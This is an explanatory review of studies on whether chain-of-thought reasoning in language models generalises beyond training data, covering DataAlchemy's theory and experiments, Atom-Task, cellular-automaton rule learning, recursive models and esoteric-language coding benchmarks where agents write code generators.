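B is the largest error a single question can produce, n is the number of training questions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no questions in common.

If B is 1, the training error is 0, there are 100,000 training questions, and δ is 5%, the last term is about 0.004. If Δ is also 0.1, the test error is at most about 0.204. This limit rises as the distributions differ more, which the paper treats as theoretical support for the claim that reasoning gets worse outside the training data.

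But an upper bound only rules out errors above it. A model that answered every question correctly would satisfy the inequality, whatever the value of Δ. To show that errors must grow, one would need a lower bound, which would have to rule out models that learn the general rule.

The theorem also gives no useful bound for the most important experiments. If a model trains on three pairs of operations and the test uses only the fourth, no test question could have come from the training distribution, so Δ is 1. In the example above, the upper bound on the error is then 2.004, but the error cannot exceed 1 by definition. The same is true when all the training strings have four letters and all the test strings have five.

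The last term also has a technical problem. The proof treats the errors on the training questions as independent samples of the model's performance, but the model has been fitted to those questions. A model could memorise them, have a training error of 0, and still do badly on other questions from the same source. The proof works for questions that were not used in training.

An earlier version of the paper also derived an upper limit on the probability of a right answer, which shrinks exponentially as a question becomes more novel. This would show that performance has to get worse, but the derivation assumes that each unfamiliar letter, operation or sequence multiplies the chance of success by a number below 1, which is more or less the claim in question.

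### Do three pairs determine the rule?

The training data may not have determined which rule the models should learn. A model trained on every pair except "turn, turn" could learn to carry out whichever operation the remaining tag names. It could also learn a narrower rule, following the remaining tag after ROT13 but always applying ROT13 after turn. Both rules give the right response to every training question, and they differ only on "turn, turn".

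Most people would choose the first rule because it is simpler and they expect a tag to mean the same thing wherever it appears. The networks behaved as if they had learned the second. This result, the most informative in the paper, shows that training on written steps does not by itself make a small network treat operations as separate, reusable parts. It does not show that a network would miss the general rule if the training data ruled out the narrow ones.

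How much data that takes depends partly on what the learner assumes. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks with T steps and a choice of D operations at each step, which makes D^T possible combinations. They proved that a suitable learner can almost always handle all of them after training on

```
D · ln(100 · D · T)
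```

combinations chosen at random, given enough examples of each. With ten operations and three steps, that is about 80 out of 1,000. With two operations and two steps, it is 12, although only four combinations exist. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about training sets as small as those of DataAlchemy.

Their learner also has a large advantage over a transformer, because it has a built-in assumption that a task consists of separate steps, whereas a transformer has to learn this structure from the data. With that assumption, three pairs would be enough to work out "turn, turn", since they include both operations in both positions.

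Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested transformers on a task with more variety. Each question is a string of ten bits, and the answer says whether the number of 1s in three secret positions is odd. The model infers the positions from examples and writes a running result for each one. There are 120 possible sets of positions. The researchers left out some of them during training and tested the models on those:

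| Left out of training | Accuracy on what was left out (%) |
|---|---|
| Every set containing both position 4 and position 6 | 96.2 |
| Every set with position 5 as the second of the three | 45.6 |

In the first case, the model had seen positions 4 and 6 separately in many other sets, and it combined them with little difficulty. In the second, none of its training examples had required position 5 at the second step, and it did no better than chance, even though it had trained on 100 of the 120 sets. So the kind of gap in the training data can matter far more than its size.

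The DataAlchemy model was trained on both operations in both positions, so a missing position does not explain its failure on "turn, turn". It may have failed because its training data had too little variety. Pruthi and colleagues used six operations and trained on a random 80% of the possible sequences, which is about 29 of the 36 pairs when each sequence has two operations. DataAlchemy's three pairs out of four is nearly the same share, but a model can rely on a fixed rule for what follows "turn" much more easily when only one operation ever does. Pruthi and colleagues' models that wrote out intermediate steps did almost perfectly on the remaining sequences. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) also reports success on new combinations.

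Success in those experiments had limits too. When Pruthi and colleagues made some operations more common in certain positions during training than in the test, accuracy fell steadily, even for models that wrote out their steps. This supports the narrower claim that a model's performance depends on how its training data cover the operations. But it also means that knowing a combination is new is not enough to predict the outcome.

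### Goedecke's objections and the larger models

The blogger Sean Goedecke criticised the first version of the paper on other grounds. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, makes three main objections:

- The task is computation and not reasoning. Reasoning involves choosing between approaches and sometimes abandoning one, which models do in ordinary language with phrases like "wait, what if we tried". A model that applies two operations in a fixed order has nothing to choose.
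- The model is too small. He puts it at about 600,000 parameters and doubts that results at this size would hold for models with billions.
- There is no comparison with people, who also rely on familiar templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and struggle outside their own fields.

He does not raise the problem of the missing combinations. He writes in his summary that the training data combined the operations "arbitrarily", but the models trained on one to three pairs in the main tests.

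The later version of the paper has a direct reply to the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models of two designs, GPT and Llama, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models did better on small departures from the training data, but they failed in the same ways on large ones. The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy questions, with these results for full-chain exact match:

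| Test | LLaMA3-8B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations, length and format | 100 | 100 |
| New combination | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One or both operations unseen | 0 | 0 |
| One operation, after training on two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30% noise | 1.09 | 0.22 |

This largely answers the part of the objection about parameter count. A network with 5,000 times the parameter count Goedecke gives also fails if it trains on the same few patterns. LLaMA3-8B's 8.52% is too high to come from coincidences like ANAN, so that model must have transferred something, but the larger Qwen model did not.

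The results for the pretrained models are less informative about what such models can do in normal use. Before fine-tuning, they answered the questions at random, which suggests that the models had not learned what the tags meant. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3.1 million examples in all, nearly seven times the number of possible four-letter strings. Training for so long on so few pairs makes even a capable model likely to learn a fixed routine, and the test then measures how well that routine transfers. Explaining ROT13 and turn in the prompt would instead have tested whether a model can apply rules that it has read. Neither test would settle how the strongest current models behave.

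Testing larger models does not answer the first objection, because they all had the same task. But Goedecke separates computation from reasoning rather sharply. Solving a problem often requires carrying out a known procedure correctly before deciding what to do next, and a model that cannot combine two familiar operations would have trouble with that part of reasoning. His claim that reasoning probably requires human language is also open to dispute, and he acknowledges that some readers told him so. Still, the objection shows that the experiments leave out a large part of what people mean by reasoning. None of the models had to search for a solution, notice a mistake or change course, so their failures can't show that models which do these things are only imitating them.

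The DataAlchemy experiments also lack a comparison with people, which would be fairly easy to add. Researchers have already given people nonsense languages and linguistics puzzles in altered spelling. Here they could show volunteers examples of three pairs of operations with meaningless tags and then ask for the fourth pair. Most people would probably get it right, which would strengthen the case that the small networks lack something human learners have. If the volunteers had never seen an operation's tag, they would have to guess, as the models did.

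## Small models that succeed outside their training data

The DataAlchemy models could not carry out "turn, turn" after training on the other three pairs of operations. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published a similar experiment with more operations and longer chains, and their models got most of the new combinations right. Other small models have succeeded on combinations, lengths and parts of a rule that were missing from their training data. The training of these successful models differed from DataAlchemy's in several ways, and only some of those differences can explain the opposite results.

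### Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues call their toy language Atom-Task. It has strings made of six Greek letters and five operations:

| Operation | Effect | Result for ααβδ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Reverses the string | δβαα |
| Substitute | Swaps α with β, γ with δ, and ε with ω | ββαγ |
| Duplicate | Writes every letter twice | ααααββδδ |
| Deduplicate | Removes repeats of a letter that stand next to each other | αβδ |
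| Rotate | Moves the first letter to the end | αβδα |

Each question gives a string and a list of operations. The model writes one line per operation, with the operations still to do, the current string and the new string. For αβδ with "duplicate, reverse, substitute", the lines contain this information:

```
duplicate, reverse, substitute    αβδ      ->  ααββδδ
reverse, substitute               ααββδδ   ->  δδββαα
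substitute                        δδββαα   ->  γγααββ
```

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on three training sets with about 5,000 steps each. One set had only single operations, another had only three-step chains, and the last mixed three-step chains with five-step chains that used at most two different operations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models to give the final string immediately. These are average scores over three runs, with 500 new questions at each length:

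| Training data | Writes steps | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 7 steps (%) | 9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Single steps | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

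There are only 125 possible lists of three operations but nearly two million lists of nine, so the models can't have learned the long lists one by one. The model trained only on single steps still got 91.8% of three-step questions right. It must have learned to work through a list from pretraining or from the prompt, which seems to have contained one worked example. Without that example, the model trained on three-step chains still got 82.5% of seven-step questions right, compared with 88.9% with it.

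To test new combinations more directly, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of the training chains and included it only as a single step. The training set had 4,000 single steps, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains. Accuracy on nine-step questions ranged from 66.7% when the excluded operation was "duplicate" to 87.1% when it was "reverse". If the test questions used the five operations equally often, about 87% of the nine-step questions contained the excluded one, so most of the right answers must have involved it. A model that had to answer immediately got only 5.5% right when the excluded operation was "reverse".

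The model needed fairly little training data, and the data did not have to be clean. Trained on a tenth of the three-step set, or about 167 chains, it still got 78.0% of five-step questions right. Corrupting a fifth of the training steps, by deleting parts of them or replacing parts with random symbols, hardly changed the scores.

### Keeping the current state in view

The next line of an Atom-Task solution depends only on the current string and the next operation, so applying "substitute" to δδββαα is the same problem whatever came before it. If the string and the operation are written down in one place, the seventh step of a long chain looks much like a step in a short one.

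Liang and colleagues tested this by changing the format of the steps. The model still wrote the name of each operation and the resulting string, but no longer repeated the input string or listed the remaining operations. To find the next operation, it had to work out its position in the question's list. Averaged over the five excluded operations, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step questions and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step questions. The effect grew with length, plausibly because it is harder to track position in a longer list. Its exact size is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. With substitute excluded, the standard deviation at seven steps was 20 percentage points.

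### From single steps to whole chains

Liang and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects the risk on a whole task to the risks of its steps. "Risk" means average loss, and the loss is larger the less probability a model gives to the right output. For a task with T steps, the theorem is

```
R(whole task)  ≤  C · (R₁ + R₂ + ... + R_T),     where C = B·k / ln 2
```

R₁ is the risk on the first step, R₂ the risk on the second step given a correct first step, and so on. B is the largest possible loss on one token, and k is the number of tokens in each step. The risk on the whole task is at most the sum of the per-step risks times a constant that does not depend on the number of steps.

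A final answer can be wrong only if some step in the chain is wrong, so the proof bounds the chance of a first mistake. Every string before that mistake is correct, so the mistake happens on the kind of input for which the theorem measures the per-step risk. The chance that any step is the first to go wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. The constant converts these chances into losses. When a model's top choice for a token is wrong, it has given the right token a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least ln 2, or (ln 2)/k when averaged over the step. The loss from a wrong final answer is at most B.

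Unlike the bound in the DataAlchemy paper, this bound can be useful even if the training data contain no complete chain, as long as the model does well on the steps the chain needs.

The theorem depends heavily on that condition, which the Atom-Task models did not fully meet. Models trained on three steps had 99.3% accuracy on three-step problems, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step. At that rate, at most about 2% of nine-step answers would have been wrong, but about 21% were. Steps in long chains must therefore have been harder than steps in short ones, perhaps because the lists were longer and repeated use of "duplicate" can produce very long strings. For such cases, Liang and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with an extra term for the difference between training and test steps.

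Even if every step stays equally hard, small error rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a chain of T steps succeeds with probability p^T:

| Reliability per step | 9 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) | 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91.4 | 36.6 | 0.004 |
| 99.9% | 99.1 | 90.5 | 36.8 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 99.0 | 90.5 |

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a chain of 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To show that errors can build up this way, Liang and colleagues constructed a task in which one mistake makes every later step wrong. The chance of failure is then exactly 1 − p^T, where p is the chance of getting each step right and T is the number of steps.

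Real errors are often not independent. A model that fails at every step of one chain in 1,000 and never fails on the others has an average reliability of 99.9% per step, and it also completes 99.9% of the chains. A later step can remove a mistake, as when "deduplicate" removes an extra α next to another α, and a model that checks its work can correct other mistakes. But reliability per step can fall as a chain gets longer, as it did in Atom-Task, and then the simple formula overestimates how many chains the model will complete.

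### A rule with one entry missing

The Atom-Task models had at least seen every operation at work. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, removed part of the rule itself, using cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. In Rule 150, a cell's new value depends on the cell and its two neighbours. It is 1 if the three contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise:

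| Old pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gray trained two-layer transformers from scratch to predict the next four rows from a random row of 101 cells. Training never scored the model's predictions for one of the eight three-cell patterns. If that pattern was 101, for instance, it appeared constantly in the model's input, but the model was never trained directly on what it turned into.

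Guessing from similar patterns, or interpolation, gives the wrong answer here every time. Changing one cell always changes an odd number of 1s to an even number or the reverse. The three patterns that differ from 101 in one place (001, 111 and 100) all give 1, while the right answer is 0. The three that differ in two places give 0, and the one that differs in all three gives 1. Suppose each pattern votes for its own value with a weight of w₁, w₂ or w₃, depending on how many places differ. The right answer's lead over the wrong one is then

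```
−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃
```

If closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones, this cannot be positive, so the vote is wrong or tied. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods, which therefore score 0% on the hidden pattern.

The transformer can do better because a wrong guess about the hidden pattern causes errors later on. In this small example, the row forms a circle and 101 is hidden:

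```
start                          0 0 1 0 1 0 0
next row                       0 1 1 0 1 1 0
row after that                 1 0 0 0 0 0 1

next row with a wrong guess    0 1 1 1 1 1 0
row after that                 1 0 1 1 1 0 1
```

The middle cell of the second row comes from the hidden pattern, so training doesn't correct the model if it predicts 1 there. But that mistake makes the cells on either side of it wrong in the next row, and training does score those cells. Gray used an equation solver to check that two consecutive rows are enough to determine the hidden values, while one row is not.

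Training still often failed. A run counted as a success if the model got at least 70% of the hidden cases right. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. On the other six, 47 of 60 runs succeeded after 220 passes, and the best models reached 100%. The hidden patterns 000 and 111 stayed difficult, with three and four successes in ten runs each. Accuracy on the hidden pattern typically stayed near zero until the model got about 85% of the visible cases right, then rose sharply. Before that point, the model's other errors probably masked the effect of its wrong guesses.

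Gray checked the explanation with a more complicated rule, in which each new value depends on five cells, and hid 8 of the 32 patterns. All ten runs succeeded when the model predicted several rows in sequence, but none did when it predicted only one. Average accuracy in the one-row runs was 63.1%, barely above the 62.5% from always giving the more common answer.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the training data contained indirect evidence about the missing entry. Gray acknowledges that the proof that interpolation fails covers only rules like Rule 150, that the models and data are tiny, and that the experiment shows what a transformer can learn but not what large language models do learn from ordinary text. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar training examples.

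Another experiment by Gray is closer to DataAlchemy. It uses seven operators on whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each question involves two of them in sequence. The model has to work out the two operators from the numbers, then apply them to a new number. Gray trained small transformers on 48 of the 49 possible pairs and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every pair. Average accuracy on the missing pair was 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%, and the best method based on similarity never exceeded 18.2%. In four pairs Gray examined closely, accuracy fell by between two fifths and four fifths when the model did not write out the intermediate values.

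### Easy examples and isolated subtasks

Models can sometimes succeed without seeing the right steps in training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. In its toy task, the prompt lists arrows that form two separate chains of points, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point.

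They prove that a very simple transformer with a slight initial tendency to follow the arrows will learn to go through the chain point by point if enough training questions start near the end. It can then answer questions that start anywhere. If every training question starts far from the end, the model learns almost nothing, even if training time grows exponentially with the length of the chains. An untrained model will almost certainly jump between the chains before it reaches the end of a long one. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

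Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. Training on difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and training on only 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, although the test problems were harder than any in training. To check whether the gain came only from more varied training data, the researchers compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Including easy problems still raised accuracy substantially, but training on very easy problems alone did not work.

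*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the same six-layer transformer on the same calculations. The task is to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary chain-of-thought model keeps everything written so far in its context, while a recursive model solves each subtask in a fresh context and passes back only the answer.

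The recursive model and the ordinary model were both nearly perfect on calculations the same length as those in training. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the ordinary model 24.5%. At three to five times the limit, the recursive model scored 92.4% and the ordinary model 10.1%, which is about what guessing a digit at random would give.

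Yang and colleagues suspected that the ordinary model relied on patterns outside the current subtask that happened to fit the training data. To test this, they planted six misleading cues, one at a time. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer in training, but not in the test. The ordinary model copied that value 92.7% of the time and got 7.0% of the answers right. The recursive model had no access to it and got 87.3% right. Across the six cues, the ordinary model scored at most 14.7% and the recursive model at least 86.0%.

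### Which differences could explain DataAlchemy's failure?

The models in this table all wrote intermediate steps, but their results on new combinations differed widely. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts, each linking one item to another, and on two-step chains of these facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the training chains, so the models learned those facts only individually, and then tested the models on chains made from them.

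| Experiment | Chains in training | Single steps in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataAlchemy | 3 of 4 pairs of operations | No | 0.01% |
| Gray, number operators | 48 of 49 pairs of operators | No | 41.8% on average |
| Liang and colleagues, one operation excluded | Three and five steps, using the other four operations | Yes | 66.7% to 87.1% on nine steps |
| Yao and colleagues | Two steps, using 95% of the facts | Yes | Nearly perfect |

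Writing down the state can't explain the difference, because the models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* also wrote the current string and the tag of the remaining operation, so they had everything they needed for the next step in one place. A visible state does help, as the Atom-Task comparison shows, but the DataAlchemy results show that it is not enough.

Pretraining does not explain the difference either. The models that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch succeeded, while a pretrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters failed on DataAlchemy's missing pair. That Qwen3 model is from the same family as the Atom-Task model and is more than three times as large. Yao and colleagues also compared networks with two, four and eight layers. The larger ones learned faster but did not generalise differently.

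The pretrained DataAlchemy models may have learned a fixed routine because they trained for so long on so few pairs of operations, whereas the Atom-Task model had only three passes through at most 5,000 examples. But long training isn't harmful in itself, since Gray's models needed longer training to find the missing entry. Training the Atom-Task model on only three pairs of operations, for both short and long periods, would help separate the effect of long training from the effect of having few pairs.

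**Variety.** DataAlchemy's training pairs fit the narrow rule that ROT13 always follows "turn", but no rule that simple fits examples combining five operations in many orders. Gray hid different numbers of a 32-entry rule's patterns during training. All ten runs succeeded with 14 patterns hidden, and none with 16. For another rule of the same size, all ten runs still succeeded with 24 hidden. How much a model must see depends heavily on the rule, so the three-quarters that DataAlchemy covered is not obviously too little.

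**Single steps.** Examples of "turn" on its own would show that the operation does not depend on ROT13 coming before it. Yao and colleagues varied the ratio of two-step chains to single facts and found that models generalised sooner when chains made up a smaller share, as long as there were enough chains to learn from. Gray's operator models had no single steps and still solved many questions about the missing pair, so single steps are not strictly necessary. Ran-Milo and colleagues separated the effect of easy examples from that of variety, but they studied reinforcement learning and harder problems, not a missing pair.

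**Irrelevant context.** After the first "turn", a DataAlchemy model that starts from HOME has written OMEH and the tag for "turn". In training, this tag appeared in the same place whenever the question was "ROT13, turn", and the correct next step was always to turn the string. The model's last line alone would therefore have given it no reason to apply ROT13. The first operation must have influenced it as well, much as the ordinary models of Yang and colleagues relied on cues from outside the current subtask.

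This explanation has the most direct experimental support, because Yang and colleagues changed only what was visible to the model, though they used a different task. If the explanation is correct, a DataAlchemy model trained on the same three pairs should get "turn, turn" right when the original question is hidden after the first step. Adding single "turn" questions to the training data, with the whole question left visible, would test the explanation based on single steps in the same setting.

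## Writing programs in rare programming languages

To test frontier models on something unfamiliar, researchers need material that is probably rare in the training data. Esoteric programming languages are one candidate, because people invent them as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models on 80 simple programming problems in five such languages. No model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of these languages, although the best models solved all 80 in Python.

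Three months later, in June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages, but let them keep files and run programs. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. As with SCAN's length split, scores went from very low to nearly perfect, but the two studies differ in so many ways that we can't attribute the whole improvement to the tools.

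### Brainfuck's eight commands

Brainfuck, the best known of the five languages, works on a row of numbered cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at 0, and a pointer marks the current cell. These are all the commands:

```
>   move the pointer one cell to the right
<   move it one cell to the left
+   add 1 to the current cell
-   subtract 1 from it
,   read one character of input into it
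.   print it as a character
[   if the current cell is 0, jump past the matching ]
]   if the current cell is not 0, jump back to the matching [
```

Computers store each character as a number, and the number for "A" is 65. This program prints an A:

```
++++++++        put 8 in cell 0
[>++++++++      add 8 to cell 1
<-]             take 1 from cell 0 and repeat until it is 0
>+.             go to cell 1 (now 64), add 1 and print
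```

The rules take a minute to learn, but even simple tasks need long programs. One of the 80 problems is to read two whole numbers and print their sum. Sharma and Chopra show a model's first attempt at it:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The program reads two characters, adds their character codes and prints the character with the resulting code. If the input is "5 7", it reads "5" (53) and the space (32), so it prints character 85, "U". A correct program has to recognise spaces and minus signs, read numbers of any length, add them without exceeding 255 in any cell, and turn the result back into digits.

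### Scores from prompting alone

Sharma and Chopra divided the problems into four difficulty levels of 20 problems each. The easy ones include printing "Hello World" and counting vowels, and the hardest include multiplying matrices and converting Roman numerals. A program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the expected output on six test inputs.

To show that the languages are rare, they counted the code repositories with each language's topic tag on the code-sharing website GitHub. On 4 May 2026, about 685,000 repositories had the Python tag.

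| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged repositories | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | A string of the eight commands | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, which the computer can read in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play, whose dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 2.5 |

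The models received a description of the language with a few examples, and then the problem. In the method that worked best, the researchers ran the model's program, showed the model the expected and actual outputs, and let it revise the program up to five times. Adding a second model as a critic did not help. Adding three solved problems to the basic prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. The models solved problems only at the easiest level.

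In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and two other models solved 79. The models could therefore solve the problems in principle. Sharma and Chopra conclude that high scores in ordinary languages depend heavily on training data, and that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages shows how little of the models' reasoning carries over.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

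Sharma and colleagues tested coding agents, which are models combined with software that lets them edit files and run commands. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs took too long to run. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session per language, in a fixed order, and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It could use an interpreter to run code in the target language without limit, and could submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission, it saw how many of the six tests the program had passed, but not the tests themselves.

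| Agent | Whitespace (%) | Shakespeare (%) | Befunge-98 (%) | Brainfuck (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

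"Xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.4 reason for longer. Two further sessions for each agent and language gave almost the same results, differing by at most two problems.

The agents had scored much closer together on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python projects, with all of them between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5 was less than three points behind Opus 4.6 there, but more than 75 points behind it here. The Kimi result may come from an older model, though, because the paper's list of settings gives the identifier of Kimi K2 Thinking.

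The test inputs are public, but the best agents probably had not seen them in training, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both came out before the benchmark did. The rules also forbade agents to search the web.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The best agents wrote very little Brainfuck themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote the first three programs directly in Brainfuck, since they only had to print or repeat text. For the fourth problem, adding two numbers, its first attempt was 1,884 characters of Brainfuck and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. It reused the Python code for later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and their instructions had not suggested it.

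The Python code keeps track of where the pointer is and what each cell is for. Suppose a program keeps a running total in cell 2 and a digit in cell 5, and the pointer starts at cell 0. The agent can write steps like those on the left, and Python produces the Brainfuck on the right:

```
go to digit             >>>>>
add digit to total      [-<<<+>>>]
go to total             <<<
```

Opus also wrote helper functions that store a number as separate decimal digits, with another cell for the sign, so that numbers could exceed the cell limit of 255. When a test failed, it could correct the Python and regenerate the whole Brainfuck program instead of finding every affected symbol among thousands by hand.

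To find out how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write Brainfuck directly. They also tried other languages for the generator:

| How the agent produced Brainfuck | Opus 4.6 (of 80) | GPT-5.4 xhigh (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python program | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript program | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust program | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply when the agents had to write the code directly. When generators were banned, the two agents scored almost the same on Brainfuck, so most of GPT-5.4's lead there came from how well it built and used generators.

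The size of the drop is somewhat hard to interpret, because the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the command line. This also stopped agents from writing scripts to test their programs automatically or do calculations, which would have been useful even without a generator, so the drop reflects the loss of all these abilities together.

Even under the ban, the agents did far better than the models in the prompting tests, where no model solved more than 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. Only 20 of the 80 are easy, so Opus must have solved at least 7 harder problems by hand, and GPT-5.4 at least 9. No model in the earlier study solved any of the harder problems.

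### Written advice and ready-made code

The weaker agents might not have thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues turned Opus's approach into written advice and gave it to three of them. The advice was to use Python as a compiler (a program that translates one programming language into another), store numbers as decimal digits, test negative and very large numbers, and fix the generator instead of its output. In a second version of the test, the agents also received a small library of helper code from the stronger agents' sessions, which contained no solutions to the problems.

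| Agent | Language | Alone (of 80) | With advice (of 80) | With advice and library (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, but the library raised Sonnet's score on Brainfuck to match Opus's. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini was building the helper code, not thinking of the idea. Haiku could not use the code even when it was provided.

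This is convincing for Brainfuck, because the library contained functions for assigning cells, doing arithmetic and printing numbers, which are hard to get right. The library also came with notes that Opus had written during its session, so the code may not be the only thing that helped, but several pages of advice had made no difference on their own.

The Befunge-98 result is much harder to explain. According to the paper's list of files, the Befunge-98 library contained only a simulator, and the agents already had an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 11 to 64 is therefore not evidence that it needed ready-made parts for a generator. Perhaps it adapted the simulator to follow its programs step by step or to run many tests at once.

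The researchers varied the number of interpreter runs allowed per problem from 3 to unlimited. With more runs, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, so its success did not come from writing more.

### What changed between March and June

The two studies used the same problems and required programs to pass the same number of tests, but almost everything else was different:

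| Difference | Prompting tests | Agent tests | Did an experiment vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot | Six, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot | Not under otherwise equal conditions |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda | No need, since each language has its own score |
| Helper programs | Impossible | Allowed, in any language | Yes, but the ban also removed the command line |
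| Interpreter | At most five revisions after feedback | Unlimited runs | Yes |
| Feedback on the official tests | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | Number of tests passed | No |
| Scored programs | One per problem | Up to three per problem | Only together with the number of interpreter runs |
| Memory | A separate prompt for each problem | One session with lasting files | No |
| Length of output | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns | No |
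| Language reference | About 80 to 140 lines | A short card with useful patterns and common mistakes | No |
| Instructions | Return only the program | Test thoroughly and don't give up before the third submission | No |
| Agent software | None | Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode | Partly |

Most of these changes made the task easier, but the feedback on the official tests became less informative. The agent software seems to matter little, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved only one or two fewer problems when run in OpenCode. In a stricter version that allowed only three interpreter runs and one submission, all the agents did worse, but their ranking stayed the same.

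The experiments therefore show that generators and repeated testing make a large difference to the strongest agents' results, but not how much the agents gained from keeping their files, from the warnings on the reference card or from being newer models.

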